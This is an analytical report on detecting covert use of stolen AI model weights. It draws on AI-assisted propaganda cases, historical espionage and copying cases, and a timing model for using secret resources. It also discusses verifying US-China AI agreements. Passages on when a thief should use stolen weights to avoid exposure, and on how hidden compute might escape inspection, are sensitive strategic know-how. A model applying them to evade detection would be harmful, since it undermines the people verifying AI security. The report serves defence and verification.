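OpenAI has published the most detailed recent reports of tracing propaganda to a model, drawing mainly on its own records. In February 2026 it banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin brand on the messaging service Telegram. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that the company found exact matches between ChatGPT's replies and comments on X and Telegram, many from accounts with no declared link to Rybar. An outsider could have seen the comments, but only OpenAI could match them to ChatGPT's replies.

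OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably at a Chinese technology company, who disguised their location to access ChatGPT and uploaded a document describing their strategy for influencing public opinion. Their prompts were in Simplified Chinese, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). People who read their posts, mostly short comments in English, did not see the prompts, the document or the users' attempts to hide their location.

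A provider can also report that its model did not write a text. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI found that its models had not generated the articles on the institute's website. Some appeared to be machine translations of a Slavic-language speaker's writing, and at least one seemed to copy an academic paper under the wrong professor's name. Operators can also use several companies' tools. A Russian operation did this to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

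The largest case so far was discovered because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian campaign against Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says these reports mentioned a fake research centre whose local staff did not know whom they were working for. The operators had also asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, so even the provider's records exaggerate what a campaign achieved.

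A stolen model on the operators' own machines would have left OpenAI no such records. The closest case is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. In 2024, analysts at the security company Recorded Future believed it used OpenAI's technology (The Next Web, 2024). By September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) had identified two uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8b that CopyCop was probably running itself.

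A man named Dougan had shown one of the scripts in a television interview with French media, according to Cyber Security News' *Russian Fake-News Network CopyCop Added 200+ New Websites*. The script helped to identify the model, while the style of the articles contributed little. The articles also contained leftover phrases such as "Please note that", which Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* treats as confirmation of machine authorship, but these phrases show only that some model wrote them. A more careful operator would have kept the script private and removed the phrases.

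### Whether propaganda needs a frontier model

CopyCop's choice of model is evidence that propaganda does not require a stolen one. Llama-3-8b has 8 billion weights, fits on a good home computer and trailed the best models by a wide margin even when it came out in 2024. The network had already published more than 19,000 articles by March of that year. Moving to its own machines hid its work from American providers, which is the main advantage a stolen model would have offered, without the risk of stealing one.

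Writing is seldom the main constraint on these operations. Ben Nimmo, who investigates them for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increases the volume of material and improves translation but does not solve the main problem, which is distribution. The Rybar case supports his point. One prompt produced seven posts for six accounts. The accounts had between 827 and more than 600,000 followers, which a better model would not have changed, and the posts got between 57 and more than 150,000 views.

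The October campaign reached politicians in several countries largely by older methods. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one of the events led a member of the European Parliament to call for an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work. OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

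Good writing did help an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and draft pitches to editors under seven invented bylines, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. Editors might have rejected more of their submissions if they had used a weaker model, though by late 2026 several open-weight models could edit an article competently.

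Fluent propaganda is very weak evidence of stolen weights, because it is almost as likely without them as with them. A frontier model would probably help most in long, personal conversations with individual targets, where it has to remember details, adapt its arguments and avoid mistakes for weeks. Those conversations happen in private messages, so analysts would see even less of the text unless a target handed it over.

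## How did past inferences from effects to stolen technology turn out?

No state has yet been publicly caught running a stolen AI model, so the track record of such inferences has to come from other technologies. In the five cases below, people asked whether a rival's new weapon, chip or hacking operation depended on someone else's work. Outsiders reached firm conclusions when they could examine a copy, but when they had only performance to go on, they argued for years or missed a real theft.

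### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years before the CIA expected one. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the agency's analysts predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated that forecast five days before the test. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, they repeated it again on 20 September, when American scientists already had debris from the explosion.

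The Air Force detected the test on 3 September, when filters for catching radioactive dust came back contaminated from a weather plane's flight between Japan and Alaska. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) reports that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, wrote to President Truman on 9 September that an atomic explosion in Asia was possible. He also listed a volcano in northern Japan, gas from an American nuclear plant, and waste or an accident at a Russian one as possible sources. From further samples, scientists concluded that a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper (a heavy shell around the core) had exploded between 27 and 30 August, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

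Analysts could tell from the debris what kind of bomb the Soviets had tested, but not where the design came from. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written in October, attributes the Soviet success to the top priority Moscow had given the programme. At a congressional hearing that month, Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviets had found "the very best way to do this job" without help. Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, pointed to the high standard of Soviet science.

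The senator's suspicion was correct. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team that joined the American bomb programme, had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1942. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says his information, combined with that of other spies, helped the Soviets to build what was effectively a copy of the American bomb. But Fuchs was exposed by decoded Soviet cables, not by the test. American codebreakers had been reading wartime cables because the Soviets had mistakenly printed duplicate pages of the random digits that were supposed to make each message unbreakable. The cables described a spy among the bomb scientists, and investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and one innocent colleague, Rudolf Peierls. According to the CIA's *Venona*, a documentary history of the codebreaking, the FBI identified Fuchs in September 1949 because he had written a paper that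 one of the cables quoted. MI5 says it had been intercepting his letters and telephone calls since July, before the test. The interception turned up nothing, and the cables were too secret to show a court, so the case depended on his confession in January 1950.

Different agencies studied the bomb and the spies. By December 1946 the codebreakers had read part of a Soviet message that listed atomic scientists, but the CIA saw little of their work. CIA analysts knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the bomb programme, but as late as July 1950, six months after Fuchs confessed, they held that the Soviets had gained nothing from the spying.

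Even if the analysts had suspected theft, the early test would have been poor evidence for it. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. On that estimate, they would have had a bomb by 1950 or 1951 without spies, still two or three years before the CIA's most probable date. Most of the surprise therefore came from a bad forecast.

The forecast was bad mainly because the analysts misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had little usable ore, and assumed that Western export controls were keeping the necessary equipment out. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in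 extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts discounted this evidence in favor of the surveys. By then, the Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals.

A rough calculation shows how little the date of the test could prove. Suppose that an analyst treats the forecast as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of s years. The bomb arrives a years ahead of the forecast for an unaided programme, and b years ahead of the forecast for a programme with stolen designs. The likelihood ratio for theft is then:

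likelihood ratio = e^((a² − b²) / 2s²)

The test came 3.8 years before the forecast date of mid-1953. If theft saves a year and a half, the test was still 2.3 years early, so b is 2.3. With an invented value of 2 for s, the likelihood ratio is about 3, which would move prior odds of 1 to 20 only to about 1 to 6. If the forecast for an unaided programme had been right, a would have been 1.5, b would have been zero, and the ratio would have been about 1.3. A better forecast would therefore have removed most of the apparent evidence of theft, even though the theft was real.

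### China's warheads

In the 1990s, a series of Chinese nuclear tests led some American analysts to suspect that stolen information about the W-88, the compact warhead on American submarine missiles, had helped China build smaller, lighter warheads. The dispute became public in 1999, when a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated China's acquisition of American technology. At the committee's urging, the intelligence agencies assessed the damage, and CIA director George Tenet published their key findings on 21 April.

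The assessment concluded that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage, and that this had "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, China also had its own reason to build small warheads, because by the 1980s its leaders feared that their missiles might not survive an enemy's first strike, and smaller warheads would let them use mobile launchers. One could therefore expect China to test a small warhead successfully sooner or later, even without American secrets.

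According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles* (1999), a 1988 Chinese paper containing data and schematic drawings was crucial to the agencies' confidence that espionage had taken place. The paper showed what China knew, but not how much its designers had used that knowledge. "We can't determine how much they got", a senior intelligence official said of the espionage, adding that experts could not tell whether China had acquired blueprints or picked up careless remarks at scientific conferences. China had also learned from the press, declassified American reports and its own research.

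Both sides in Washington used this uncertainty to support their case. The Congressional Research Service's *China* records critics' complaints that the Clinton administration had responded slowly, run too narrow an investigation and played down unfavourable information. President Clinton answered that China had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), the Cox committee conceded in its report that "so much is unknown" about how far the losses had accelerated China's programme. One of its members, Representative John Spratt, thought it "a reach" to claim that stolen secrets had put China's warhead designs on a par with America's. In a June commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (1999) pointed out that China had been trying to modernise its missiles for well over a decade.

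The argument was therefore about how much the stolen information had affected the programme. Neither the tests nor the document could settle the argument, because nobody could observe how the programme would have gone without that information.

### A bomber on display and a chip on sale

Western observers recognised the Soviet Tu-4 bomber as a copy within minutes of seeing it. At a Moscow air show on 3 August 1947, they watched three aircraft fly past that looked exactly like the American B-29. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* says that they at first took these for B-29s that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Union during the war. The Soviets were known to hold three, but then a fourth aircraft appeared, a transport that closely resembled the bomber. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article from Canada's national science museums, describes the transport's appearance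 alongside the other three as proof that Soviet factories were producing a copy.

The first three aircraft did not help distinguish the two explanations, since observers would have seen the same thing either way. The fourth was strong evidence of copying because the Soviets were thought to have only three originals. The lag was also short, since the Tu-4 had first flown on 19 May, 11 weeks before the show, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

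Western analysts recognised the copy but could not tell from that how many the Soviets would build. Russian sources give a total of 847, whereas Western estimates put as many as 1,300 in service by 1954. American analysts also overcorrected after the atomic test. In October 1949 the Air Force estimated that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, but even at the end of 1951 they had only a handful of deliverable weapons.

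In 2022 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, examined a chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC, a Chinese company under American sanctions that restricted its access to the most advanced equipment, had made the chip. It belonged to the 7-nanometre generation, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area. The most advanced SMIC process TechInsights had seen until then was 14 nanometres, and its *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung* calls the change "a big jump".

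Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* quotes TechInsights' judgement that its first images of the SMIC chip suggested a "close copy" of the process used by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying its technology. TechInsights later reported "many similarities" after a fuller comparison. The chips had been shipping since July 2021, so anyone could have bought one for about a year before an analyst looked inside. They were in an obscure Bitcoin machine, where few people would have expected to find China's most advanced manufacturing.

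Once experts had the chip, they knew SMIC could make it, but they still disagreed about what to call the process. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared three spacings that determine how tightly a chipmaker can pack transistors. Two were the same as in TSMC's older 10-nanometre process, and the third was larger. Matching dimensions may be a sign of copying, but chipmakers that buy similar machines and face the same physical limits may also arrive at them separately. Even if SMIC imitated TSMC, experts could not tell from the chip whether SMIC had stolen documents, hired engineers or studied lawfully bought TSMC chips.

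### American hacking tools in Chinese hands

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools it had taken from the Equation Group, a team that security researchers have long linked to the NSA. The most damaging release, in April 2017, included a tool that helped spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world a month later, so from then on nobody could infer much from finding that an attacker had an Equation Group tool.

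Symantec's *Buckeye*, published by the American security company in May 2019, reports that a Chinese group of the same name began using a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor, in March 2016, before the leak. A backdoor gives an intruder a hidden way into a computer. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers found and repurposed elite NSA-linked tools* lists telecommunications companies, research firms and educational institutions among the targets, in Belgium, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Just over three years passed between the first known attack and Symantec's report.

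The dates rule out the public leak as Buckeye's source, and the variants it used support the same conclusion. In a statement carried by Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec says the variants appeared to be newer, modified versions of the leaked tools, but does not say who had modified them. Symantec believed that Buckeye had recovered the tools from an attack on itself and then used them on others, which Symantec had never seen a group do before. The European Union's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, was more cautious. Its *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) says that Gothic Panda, another name for Buckeye, "may have used" the tool and that nobody knows how the group got it.

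Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own custom program that exploited two Windows flaws, one of which Microsoft did not fix until March 2019. Lechtik and Grossman (2019) re-examined that program in *UPSynergy* and concluded that the group seemed to have developed some of its capabilities in-house. An investigator who had judged Buckeye only by its success would have had to guess how much of that success came from the Americans.

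In the other case, experts at first credited a Chinese group with an American tool. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw after the American defence company Lockheed Martin reported that hackers were exploiting it. Researchers attributed the exploit to a Chinese group called APT31. Four years later, Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* showed that APT31 had replicated EpMe, an exploit from the American Equation Group. *Jian*, a shorter account by the same company, says that APT31 cloned EpMe in 2014 and used the clone from at least 2015.

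Two teams can find a flaw independently, so an attack on the same flaw was not enough to show copying. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also found similar code, shared constants, an identical memory layout and traces specific to Equation Group tools. Programmers can arrange such details in many ways, so two working separately are very unlikely to make all the same choices.

The public did not have the American original until the Shadow Brokers released it in 2017. Researchers did not compare it with the Chinese copy until 2021, because they believed they already knew who had written the copy. The NSA had the original all along and may have recognised the copy earlier without saying so.

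### Specimens and performance

The table lists the two hacking tools separately because their lags differ. Each lag runs from the first known use to public recognition of the copying or theft, except where noted.

| Case | What outsiders observed | What they concluded at the time | What later proved true | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Radioactive debris | A Soviet plutonium bomb, the result of Soviet effort | Spies had supplied much of the design and saved a year or two | About 7 years from the start of Fuchs's spying to his identification |
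| Tu-4 bomber, 1947 | Four aircraft in flight | Captured B-29s, then within minutes a copy | A copy, of which the Soviets built 847 | 11 weeks |
| Chinese warheads, 1990s | Nuclear tests and a 1988 document | Espionage had "probably accelerated" the programme | China had American secrets, but their effect remains disputed | 11 years from the document to official confirmation |
| SMIC chip, 2022 | The chip itself | A "close copy" of TSMC's process | The advance was real, but the chip could not show how SMIC had made it | About 1 year |
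| Buckeye's backdoor, 2016 | Code left on victims' computers | An American tool, obtained before the leak | No public explanation of how the group got it | Just over 3 years |
| Jian, 2017 | Code from an attack | A Chinese group's own exploit | A clone of an American exploit | About 6 years |

The conclusive cases all involved a specimen, meaning the copied thing itself or enough of it to compare with the original. The identical memory layout in Jian was better evidence than the chip's spacings because the task didn't require it. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than shared useful choices, because physics or customers may force rivals to make the same ones.

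Performance was weak evidence of theft in both nuclear cases because the rival had other ways to achieve the same result. It could also mislead in either direction. The CIA's analysts underrated a theft that had happened, while some of China's critics may have credited espionage with progress that China would have made anyway. Both cases began with performance but advanced mainly through specimens of copied information, namely the paper quoted in a Soviet cable and the drawings in a Chinese document.

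Nobody has publicly established how Buckeye got its backdoor or how SMIC learned its process, even though analysts had specimens to examine. An analyst also can't tell from a specimen how widely the copier is using the technology.

### What carries over to model weights

Model weights are excellent for this kind of comparison. Engineers at SMIC and TSMC might settle on the same spacing for good reasons, but two developers who train separately do not end up with the same weights. An investigator would not need the whole file. If 100 weights were recovered from a thief's server and each had as much as a 1 in 100 chance of matching the original by accident, all 100 would match by accident about once in 10²⁰⁰ tries. Those weights would fit in a few hundred bytes, but they would have to come from a copy that the thief had not retrained or compressed. For an altered copy, the investigator would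 need far more of the file and one of the tests that tolerate changes.

A specimen of a stolen frontier model is hard to get. The Tu-4 had to fly to be useful, SMIC had to deliver its chip to customers, and Buckeye had to run its tools on victims' computers, but a thief can use a stolen model without it leaving the data centre. The model is too large to put on a drone that an enemy might shoot down and inspect, or on a laptop that a spy might lose. Even when hackers use it, only its commands reach the victim.

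Outsiders can study a covertly used model only through its replies, much as they could study the Soviet bomb in 1949 only through the debris that drifted out of the test site. Chemists had to work with whatever isotopes the bomb produced, but a model's owner can plant a mark in the weights beforehand. The owner could then recognize the model as its own, though only if enough of the model's text reaches it. The chemists could not tell whose design the bomb used.

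The owner has an advantage over the researchers who examined Jian, since it already holds the original and doesn't need a leak to make a comparison. But it may never receive the suspect file, because the people who have the file think they know where it came from. A security company that found an unfamiliar model on a hacker's server might well record it as a Chinese open-weight model, much as researchers recorded Jian as APT31's own work. It would help if the company routinely sent the leading developers a few technical details, such as the sizes of the model's tables.

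Outsiders can forecast a rival's progress in AI much better than the CIA could forecast Soviet progress. Evaluators regularly test the models that companies release, so an error of four years is very unlikely. For a secret military model, though, analysts are in the same position as the CIA was in 1949. They would have to reason from the rival's supply of chips, as their predecessors reasoned from uranium, and would be tempted to assume that export controls are working. Before they blame theft, they should look for reports of smuggled chips or rented computing, which might be today's equivalent of the calcium shipments.

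The spy cases suggest that investigators could also find proof in a suspect's own messages and files. Codebreakers exposed Fuchs by reading the Soviets' messages to one another, and the 1988 document showed what China held. For stolen weights, similar proof could come from a message between engineers that named the stolen model, or an internal file that listed its layers. But a matching file, like the one in the Llama3-V case, may show only that somebody copied the design, so investigators would still want some of the weight values.

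Proof of copying would not always mean that somebody had broken into the owner's network. If Symantec was right, Buckeye got the NSA's tool because the Americans had sent it to a machine that Buckeye controlled or could inspect, not by breaking into the NSA's computers. AI companies take a similar risk whenever they install a model on hardware that a customer runs, which is how Mistral lost the model that became miqu. An owner that found a copy of its weights abroad would therefore need to check every place it had installed them before concluding that a state had hacked it.

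## How soon would covert use become visible?

Outsiders would probably become suspicious of a stolen model within days if it were sold publicly, but they might need years to learn of one used inside an intelligence agency. In the historical cases, recognition took between 11 weeks and about seven years, and a bomber or bomb design was still valuable by then. Stolen weights lose their value much sooner, because anyone may be able to download an equally good model within months. The delay also depends on when the thief chooses to use the model and for what.

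### When to use a secret

Any use of a secret asset may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for what they call a cyber resource, a means of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers. Their model has three main terms:

- Stealth (S) is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the probability that it will still work if the attacker leaves it alone.
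- The stakes (s) are what the attacker would gain by using it now. The attacker knows today's stakes but knows only how likely each level is in the future.

The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. If G is the average gain on those occasions and w is the discount on gains that come one period later (0.9 for a year), the value of the resource, V, is:

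V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + wSV) + Pr(s < T) × wPV

which gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year. An attacker who waits for a 5 or a 6 gains 5.5 on average per use but acts in only one year out of three. With a persistence of 80 percent and a stealth of 10 percent, the best threshold is 3, meaning the attacker acts on a roll of 3 or more. If stealth rises to 80 percent, the best policy is to act every year, and the resource is worth almost three times as much. Higher persistence raises the threshold, because an unused resource is more likely to remain usable.

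Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several real cases. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Any of these flaws might have been discovered at any time, so Stuxnet's makers had good reason to use it quickly. It then escaped detection for 17 months. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan and got its way within three days. But the importers then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have saved this leverage for a more important dispute, because it would have lasted for years if unused.

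They also warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see in quiet times, since an attacker may be saving its best resources for a crisis.

### Why a thief would not wait long

Stolen weights differ from a software flaw in two ways. First, the owner of the software can fix the flaw, but the owner of a model can't disable a copy in somebody else's data centre. A thief that is exposed loses its secrecy and perhaps faces sanctions or retaliation, but it still has the model. Second, the weights lose their advantage even if nobody discovers the theft, whereas a software flaw may stay useful for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite research finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two web browsers over three years.

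Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that an unused software flaw has a 99 percent chance of remaining useful from one month to the next, and that a stolen model has an 85 percent chance of staying ahead of the open-weight models. The model then keeps its lead for a little under seven months on average, near the top of AISI's range for hacking skills. With a monthly discount of 0.99 and the same die, the formula gives these policies:

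| Chance that a month of use exposes the secret | When to use a software flaw | When to use stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | On a roll of 3 or more | Every month |
| 50 percent | On a roll of 5 or more | On a roll of 3 or more |
| 95 percent | On a roll of 6 | On a roll of 4 or more |

A thief should therefore start using the model soon after taking it and use it constantly for quiet work, such as research or translation. It has some reason to hold back only the conspicuous uses, and more reason if a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as Axelrod and Iliev think they do in international affairs. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the thief should save a use with a 50 percent risk of exposure for when the stakes are 16 or 32.

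The only drawback of use that the formula includes is the loss of the secret. A government that feared war, or the collapse of a treaty it valued, might not use the model at all. Axelrod and Iliev say such political consequences belong in the estimate of gains, but they offer no way to measure them.

### What a small monthly risk adds up to

If covert use has the same chance, q, of coming to light every month, the chance of exposure within n months is:

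1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Monthly chance of exposure | Within 4 months | Within 7 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4 percent | 7 percent | 11 percent |
| 5 percent | 19 percent | 30 percent | 46 percent |
| 20 percent | 59 percent | 79 percent | 93 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent | 99 percent | Over 99 percent |

All the monthly probabilities are illustrative. With a 5 percent chance of exposure each month, the thief is more likely than not to go undetected for 13 months. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, so four times out of five the thief would still be undetected when a model of similar quality became free to download. If the stolen model's lead instead has a 15 percent chance of ending each month, as above, exposure comes first only about 26 percent of the time.

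A longer lead gives investigators more time but also makes the theft more rewarding. Anthropic argues in a policy essay that tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. A thief who faced a 5 percent risk of exposure each month would then have a 46 to 71 percent chance of being exposed before rivals caught up. Taking a model before its release would lengthen the lead.

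The risk of exposure is unlikely to be constant. It probably rises as more people learn the secret, and it may jump if the owner discovers the break-in and starts looking for its model.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the security industry's term for how long an intruder is in a network before being discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Endigest's automated summary of the report gives an average of 122 days for these two kinds of case. The IT worker cases are a rough guide to how long a disloyal employee might go undetected.

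The worst cases last longer. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a backdoor called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Spies used it on devices at the edge of companies' networks, which ordinary security software does not cover. Axelrod and Iliev cite an older average of 312 days for attacks through previously unknown flaws.

A weights thief would behave much more like these spies than like the criminals included in the 14-day median who announce themselves by demanding a ransom. Even the espionage figures are probably too low, because they leave out intruders nobody has found. They also measure only how long the break-in stays hidden, and a thief can leave the owner's network as soon as it has copied the weights and then use the model for years.

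Dwell time also affects what investigators can reconstruct, because companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. An owner that discovered a spy after 122 days would have no record of the first month, and one that took 400 days would have no record of roughly the first ten. The owner might know that somebody had gotten in but not whether they had taken any weights. Victims of an AI-run attack have the same problem, because they need to know when it took place to argue that no open-weight model available at the time could have carried it out.

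### Estimates for each use

The estimates in the table are judgements based on the nearest available cases. They distinguish noticing that something has happened from suspecting that a stolen model is behind it.

| Use | First visible sign | Suspicion of stolen weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Days | Days to weeks if the original is public, months if it is not | Disguised models since 2024, none stolen by a state |
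| Cyber operations | Two weeks to a year or more | Years, unless the attacker exposes a server | Dwell times and two stolen hacking tools |
| Influence operations | Weeks to months | A year or more, sooner if the weights carry a watermark | One propaganda network that ran its own models |
| State agencies | Possibly none | Years | Spy cases and reasoning about leaks |
| Internal AI research | Six months or more | Years, if ever | Reasoning about training times |

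The best evidence comes from public products, where users raised doubts about disguised models within days, but those users were comparing them with models they already knew. If the owner had never released the stolen model, recognition would depend on the owner's own tests. An owner that tested every major rival product on the day of its release might have a result that week. If it tested the whole market every three months, a new product would go untested for six weeks on average.

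In cyber operations, the victim has to notice the attack before anyone can investigate whether a stolen model was used. Victims can notice quickly if the attacker wants to cause damage. When Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the company noticed promptly and cleaned up 30,000 workstations within four days. Identifying the tools takes longer. It took about three years in the Buckeye case and six in the Jian case, even though the researchers had code to examine. A quick answer is most likely if the attacker is careless, for example by leaving a server or control panel exposed.

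For influence operations, the closest case is CopyCop. Recorded Future identified the models the network used about a year after first drawing conclusions about its use of AI. If the owner of stolen weights had put a watermark in them, the lag would depend mainly on how soon someone sent the owner a long enough sample of unaltered text.

Covert use by a state agency would probably come to light through people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors as highly feasible ways to check for secret AI work. How soon they would expose the secret depends on how many people know it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of exposure is about 18 percent a year, or 1.7 percent a month. If 2,000 people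 know, it is about 86 percent a year. An agency that wanted to keep the secret would therefore tell its analysts that they had a new model, but not where it came from.

The first outward sign of internal AI research would be a better model from the thief. If the thief spent three months on experiments and another three on training, the new model would appear after about six months, when the stolen one might already have lost its lead. The thief's main weakness may again be the number of people who know, since a research team would find it hard to study a model closely without noticing whose it was.

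### Hidden projects under a US-China agreement

Forecasters have also estimated how long a government could hide an AI programme that broke an international agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The estimates mostly concern hidden chips rather than stolen models.

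Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the two governments would enforce the deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through the manufacturers' customer records, and move them all to data centres that both sides could inspect. The project thinks they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The project gives such an effort a less than 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting.

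The decade rests mainly on the assumptions that progress depends largely on computing power and that inspectors can find nearly all of it. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. But inspectors might miss some of the rest, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a July study of how to enforce such agreements. The study measures sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power. It concludes that inspectors could mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if somebody did. The scenario also assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. The inspection technology would take another year or two to develop.

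Readers have challenged both the conclusion and the assumptions. A commenter on the project's blog argues that a hidden programme could benefit China even if it never won, because the agreement would slow the United States down. If so, a success rate below 10 percent would not deter anyone. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reader predicts that researchers will find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. Plan A requires research to be open, so a hidden programme could use the algorithm as soon as it appeared. A defender of the plan replies that if only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge. Another participant expects about 90 percent of improvements in algorithms to depend on large amounts of computing, so a small programme could make little use of them. None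 of these readers offers data. The disagreement over how much computing better algorithms will need matters most for the estimate of a decade.

Theft would undermine the estimate in a different way. The decade is the time China would need to develop its own models on hidden chips, and a stolen model would give it a large head start. Plan A tries to prevent theft by making the connections between its data centres and the outside world so slow that copying the weights would take decades, and by having guards search everyone for storage devices. These precautions would protect only models trained after they were in place, so they would do nothing about a copy stolen from a company in 2026.

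### Detection in time

Arms-control specialists ask whether inspectors would detect cheating soon enough for the other side to respond, a standard known as timely detection. For AI, that depends on the breakout time, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines as the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. Inspectors who need a year to detect an attempt could do so in time if breakout takes three years, but not if it takes three months.

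Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this test to a pause like Plan A's. He cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which separates three tasks: collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and taking countermeasures in time. His own condition for a pause with plenty of time left to run is:

detection delay + response delay < time the cheat needs to catch up

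In his main example, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of honest compliance and to 5.7 months after two. Detection within one year is therefore an adequate standard at the start of the pause but not a year later. If the weaker country started cheating at the end of the first year, inspectors who found out ten months later would meet that standard, but the country would have caught up more than a month earlier.

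A thief with the leader's weights has no catching up to do, so Gan's analysis of rivals with equal capability and equal computing power is a better guide to this case. In that analysis, the time available for detection and response depends on how far ahead a cheat must get for its lead to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, the time available is 12 months at the start of the pause, 7.0 months after a year and 3.9 months after two. If six months' progress is enough, the figures are 6.0, 3.3 and 1.7 months. A thief with fewer chips than the leader would take longer, but the stolen model would offset much of the shortage. In Gan's model, a top-expert AI makes research ten times as fast as the first AI able to automate machine-learning engineering, using the same chips. Research speed rises only with the square root of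 computing power, so matching that gain with the weaker AI would take a hundred times as many chips.

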